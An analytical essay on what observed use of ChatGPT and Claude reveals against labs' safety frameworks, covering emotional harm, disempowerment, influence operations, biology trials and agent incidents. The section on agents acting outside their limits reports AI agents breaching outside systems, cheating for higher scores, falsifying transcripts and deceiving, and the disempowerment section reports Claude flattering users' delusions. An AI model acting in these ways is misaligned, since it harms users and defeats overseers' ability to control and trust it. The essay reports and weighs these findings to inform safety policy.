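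A lab can learn more from the earlier steps of its threat model. If 2 of 40 confirmed attackers got past its safeguards last year and 10 of 40 did this year, the risk has probably risen, even though no attack has yet succeeded.

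## What observed use has shown against what was assumed

The labs' best published figures are on emotional harm, which their safety frameworks mostly left out. In October 2025, OpenAI first estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. At the time, neither its framework nor Anthropic's had a threshold for emotional harm. Both had thresholds for biological weapons, but the public evidence on real attempts consists largely of a few cases that Anthropic chose to describe.

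| Harm | Finding | Denominator | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a week, October 2025 | Automated; precision and recall unpublished |
| Severe risk of distorting a user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, December 2025 | Claude as classifier, compared with human ratings |
| Fraud, influence operations, cybercrime and state surveillance | Over 40 networks in 20 months | Unknown | OpenAI's investigations |
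| Possible biological weapons work | 5 cases | Unknown | Anthropic's safeguards and investigations |
| Agents breaking into outside systems | 3 breaches | 141,006 test runs | Anthropic's search of old transcripts |

### Emotional harm

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a typical week about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, notes that OpenAI's chief executive had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. With that many users, the percentages would mean about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, some of whom belong to more than one group.

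OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low rates considerably. It published neither the precision nor the recall of its detection. Suppose that 0.15% is the share of users its system flagged, and that the system catches half of the real cases. The true rate is then about 0.10% if the system also wrongly flags one user in 1,000, and about 0.28% if it wrongly flags one in 10,000.

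The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT makes people's mental health worse. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan during the year. This yearly US figure isn't directly comparable with a weekly global one, but it suggests that any product with 800 million users would have many who already had suicidal thoughts. To measure ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would have to follow users over time or compare them with similar people who don't use it.

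Safety frameworks had hardly considered the harm that can come from a lonely user growing attached to a chatbot. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's tracked categories in April 2025. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, but it concerns models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs on a large scale.

OpenAI already tested how its models handled suicide and self-harm when it launched GPT-5, but according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. It later wrote a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. The version of GPT-5 already in use behaved as OpenAI wanted in 27% of them, and the updated version in 92%. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to go wrong, so the 27% doesn't describe ordinary chats. But it shows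 that a model could pass the tests required for release and still do badly on a problem that affected hundreds of thousands of people a week.

OpenAI also estimated that the update cut unsatisfactory responses in real traffic by 65% for mental health emergencies and for suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It gave no absolute rates, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

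OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, gave no new estimate of how many users were in crisis. In August, Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still applied the earlier estimate of 0.15% to 900 million users, which gave 1.35 million people a week. That calculation assumes the rate stayed the same for ten months, during which OpenAI changed the model and gained users.

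The newer figures mostly measure the model's behaviour. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's newer models followed the company's policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. Outside researchers also found improvements over GPT-4o. The Journal counted at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in the previous year. These links don't prove that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths, and reporters can count only cases that relatives, courts or police make public.

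### Anthropic's disempowerment study

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a less visible harm, disempowerment, in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person disempowered if that person comes to believe false things about the world, makes value judgements that aren't truly their own, or acts against their own values. As an example of the last, a man who dislikes confrontation might send his sister an angry message that Claude wrote.

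A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment, because they could rarely tell from a chat what a person values or what they do afterwards.

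Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 in the sample. In these, Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. A lab that looked only at the overall average would miss how much the results varied by topic. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

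Claude more often agreed too readily with what users already believed than made something up outright, which was rare. Users then built on each confirmation. In one group of conversations, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude answered with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it wrote romantic messages that users sent word for word.

Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048%, users had apparently adopted a false belief, and some of them had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, often by sending a message Claude had drafted, and many regretted it. Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a likely lower bound, since few people return to a chatbot to report regret, but classifier errors could also have inflated them. If the classifier wrongly found a false belief in one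 conversation in 5,000, errors would account for about 40% of the 0.048%.

The validation leaves some doubt about the severe cases too. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale, but this counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. The first filter also missed just over 10% of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating the rates as precise.

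To look for trends, the researchers used over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps these longer. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the people giving ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

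Labs have long used people's ratings to train models, on the assumption that people prefer answers that are good for them. In observed use, however, conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted a false belief. Ratings were much lower where users had acted against their values. A lab that relied on complaints would therefore hear from people who regretted what they had done, but seldom from people who still held the false belief.

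These results can't show whether Claude is safer than ChatGPT, because OpenAI counted users while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations. If every user had one troubling conversation among 20 each week, the weekly rate would be 100% of users and 5% of conversations.

### Fraud, influence operations and cybercrime

Many early threat models of AI propaganda focused on text. In a 2023 report, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues expected language models to make influence operations cheaper, easier to scale and possibly more persuasive. Cases published since suggest that operators do use models this way, but also use them for a lot of office work.

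Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks. It concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and had gained no new offensive capability from its models. In the full report, OpenAI (2025) adds that the groups it banned were building AI into their existing workflows instead of designing new ones around it. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes the same pattern in the February 2026 cases, which included romance scams and fake legal services. OpenAI banned one network that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and combined manual prompting with an automated chatbot.

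Google's threat intelligence group reached much the same conclusion in January 2025, finding that attackers used Gemini to work faster but not to develop new techniques. By November it had found malware that queried a language model while running. That same month, Anthropic described GTG-1002, the espionage campaign in which Claude did most of the tactical work. Together, the three companies' reports support the early assumption of faster, cheaper attacks, but by late 2025 they no longer supported the idea that AI only assisted a human operator.

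Whether a capability is new also matters less than OpenAI's wording implies. If AI lets a fraudster approach ten times as many people with an ordinary lie, the harm can grow tenfold without any new technique. A framework that tracks only new capabilities would miss this increase.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented bylines in about a dozen outlets, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Russian campaign ran a fake think-tank in Latin America, and politicians in several countries probably commented publicly because of its work. OpenAI placed the Russian campaign in Category 5 of a six-step scale of impact, higher than any operation it had rated before.

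That rating measures the whole operation, not just AI's part in it. Antoniuk (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the think-tank's published material appeared to be original research by local employees, who did not know whom they were working for. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports (Il Tempo, *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*).

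Those internal reports gave OpenAI an unusually good view of the operation. A more careful group that wrote its reports elsewhere would have been harder to find and understand, so the published cases probably over-represent careless operators. The reports were also unreliable. CNA writes that the operators asked the models to find incidents the operators could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

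Nobody can calculate a rate from cases like these. OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts the Russian and Iranian campaigns used, and it doesn't know how many similar campaigns it missed. Forty networks in 20 months is two a month, but that figure depends on how many investigators OpenAI employs, which leads they follow and which cases they publish.

OpenAI claims that ChatGPT flags more scams than it helps carry out, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. This is encouraging, but a fraudster can send one message written with ChatGPT to thousands of people, while someone who asks whether an email is a scam mainly protects herself.

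Refusals are also hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister for a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who also asked it to edit status reports on a much wider effort. A count of blocked requests would include the refusal as a success but wouldn't show whether the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT.

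### Biological weapons

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. The companies acted on the test results without waiting for someone to make an attempt.

Little has been published about real attempts. When Anthropic disclosed the cases of the five scientists in September 2026, it did not say how many accounts were screened or how many requests were flagged.

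Experiments provide better evidence on one step: whether a model helps an untrained person do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

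Those percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a standard calculation gives a range of possible effects, from AI lowering the success rate by about 9 percentage points to raising it by 6, which would nearly double it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models did not substantially increase novices' completion of the whole process but may have helped modestly with parts of it.

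Anthropic's planning trial had produced a much more alarming result, with far higher scores for people using Claude. The two trials are compatible because writing a plan and keeping cells alive are different skills. But they suggest that a lab shouldn't use a score for written plans to estimate an attacker's chance of success. Using the main result of Hong and colleagues instead would be just as unwise. Taken literally, it is a negative uplift, so a lab that put it into its threat model would conclude that giving novices AI reduces risk.

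Neither the trial nor the published cases establish how much risk newer models pose. The trial's participants used models from mid-2025, and a model better at interpreting a photograph of a failed experiment might help more. The trial also provides little evidence about how much models would help skilled attackers, because it studied novices. A trained virologist already knows how to culture cells but might want help with design or with an unfamiliar technique.

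Attackers may also use downloaded models, and no lab has a record of that use. Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the leading closed models.

### Agents acting outside their limits

The incidents of 2026 contradicted two basic assumptions about containment: that a test environment described as closed was closed, and that staff would notice and stop an escape.

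The evidence on motive is more mixed. Researchers had long predicted that a model rewarded for cheating in training would learn to get around obstacles elsewhere, and Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments supports this. OpenAI and METR both trace the attack on Hugging Face to the agents' efforts to do well on their tasks, though they disagree about the details. Nothing published about the attack requires the theory that a model might pursue long-term aims of its own. This is only partly reassuring, because some agents also tried to falsify their transcripts, and an agent that pursues only a high score can still do serious damage.

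The incidents are also evidence against treating each run as an independent risk. Anthropic found three breaches in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Its later search found four in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. The rate is lower mainly because most of those transcripts came from work in which a breach was unlikely. In OpenAI's test, about 700 of 1,200 agents (58%) joined the attack because they could exchange messages and had similar reasons to cheat. None of these figures predicts how often an agent will misbehave for a customer.

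OpenAI's tests before a later release found related problems, as they are meant to under the frameworks. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI abandoned the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because the model too often departed from its instructions, tended to deceive and did not always disclose its steps. The model also sometimes used outside tools even when doing so was risky.

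### What labs changed because of use

The clearest documented change came in October 2025, when OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It had used data from real conversations to define and measure these problems. But the Raine family had sued OpenAI two months earlier and the press was reporting other cases, so the data were probably not the only reason for the change.

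In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models and introduced a data retention rule for its strongest models. Most of the incidents behind the higher estimate came from tests, not from customers' use.

None of these changes altered a capability threshold. Usage data mostly show what people ask for and how the model responds, so a lab can learn a lot from them without finding a reason to change a threshold. But if a lab's framework is built only on such thresholds, the lab has no formal place to record that a common, moderately serious harm is growing.

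### Observed harm or precaution

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2023 that the debate about AI's harms was happening in a "data vacuum" and that companies should publish regular reports on how people use their products. In later essays they argued that estimates of the chance of human extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, though they don't dismiss catastrophic risk. They prefer policies that help in many possible futures, such as gathering better evidence and strengthening society's defences.

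Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that companies be required to report a narrow class of severe events to the government and be able to report lesser ones voluntarily. They argue that without such data, policymakers can't easily tell speculative concerns from substantiated harms, or design rules that reduce harm without blocking useful products.

Other researchers object that some harms are too grave to wait for. The first International AI Safety Report, of January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may act too early on weak evidence, or wait for strong evidence and act too late. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published the same year, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell pointed out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They proposed that the first rules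 for AI should make companies produce the evidence.

Suppose AI creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which would justify considerable spending on prevention. Observation alone cannot settle whether the risk is that high, because ruling it out at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 30,000 years without an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the same lack of data makes it impossible to distinguish one in 10,000 from one in 10 million. At the lower rate, the expected toll is one death every ten years, and the money might save more lives elsewhere.

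The emotional harm cases support Narayanan and Kapoor, because the frameworks focused on imagined catastrophes and set no threshold for a harm that was already affecting users. The biology trial also supports their argument, since it found a much smaller effect than the planning scores had suggested. But a modest result for novices in 2025 doesn't justify removing the safeguards to see what happens. The case for acting on a model of the risk is much stronger for biological weapons, provided that the lab states its assumptions and replaces them as evidence arrives.

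The agent incidents partly support both modelling risks in advance and tying policy to observed harm. Researchers had predicted this kind of cheating, so modelling was useful. But OpenAI also had real warnings for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A policy tied to observed harm would have come too late if it counted only injuries, but in time if it also counted near misses.

### Who chooses the evidence

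Both sides depend on what the labs publish. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) blames the gaps in knowledge largely on the companies' "intentional opacity". The day after OpenAI published its mental health figures, Steven Adler, who led safety research projects there until late 2024, objected in the New York Times that the company had given no rates for earlier months, so readers could not tell whether the problem was growing.

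OpenAI can publish regular figures on ChatGPT use when it chooses to. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data to track changes in how often people use individual plans and for what range of tasks. Tracking users in crisis the same way would require more careful measurement, but OpenAI made a first estimate in 2025.

OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, shows how a choice of measure can make a company look better. Teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without a break, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An average is little guide to the few who are most at risk. In nearly half of the conversations with a reminder to take a break, the teenager paused or left within five minutes, but OpenAI gave no comparison with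 conversations without one, and some of those teenagers would have left anyway.

On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of more than a dozen teen accounts, in which ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that the testers may have finished before the parental controls became active. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. The test is too small to estimate how often alerts fail across millions of families, but it can reveal a kind of failure that average minutes of use per day can't.

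Outsiders can also study what users say in public. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven families of chatbots. Users complained most often about wrong or unreliable answers. Other worries varied by product, with privacy more prominent for Gemini and security for Claude. No lab chose this evidence, but it is still biased, because the researchers collected top-ranking posts, and people who are being deceived by a chatbot, or using one to deceive others, have little reason to post about it.

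The charge of selective publication is only partly fair to Anthropic. The company let its staff publish a study that found that users often reward Claude for misleading them, and that the problem appeared to grow around the time of two major releases. A company interested only in its reputation would probably have withheld it. The critics have a stronger case on biology. Gailmard and colleagues note that Anthropic's chief executive warned publicly about biological risk on the basis of internal studies the company had not released.

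Labs can justify secrecy about some harms more easily than others. Details of how a request for weapons help got past a classifier could help the next attacker, so a lab can cite safety for withholding them. A monthly rate of users in crisis would help nobody do harm, so a lab would need another reason to withhold it, such as privacy, doubts about its measurements or fear of lawsuits.
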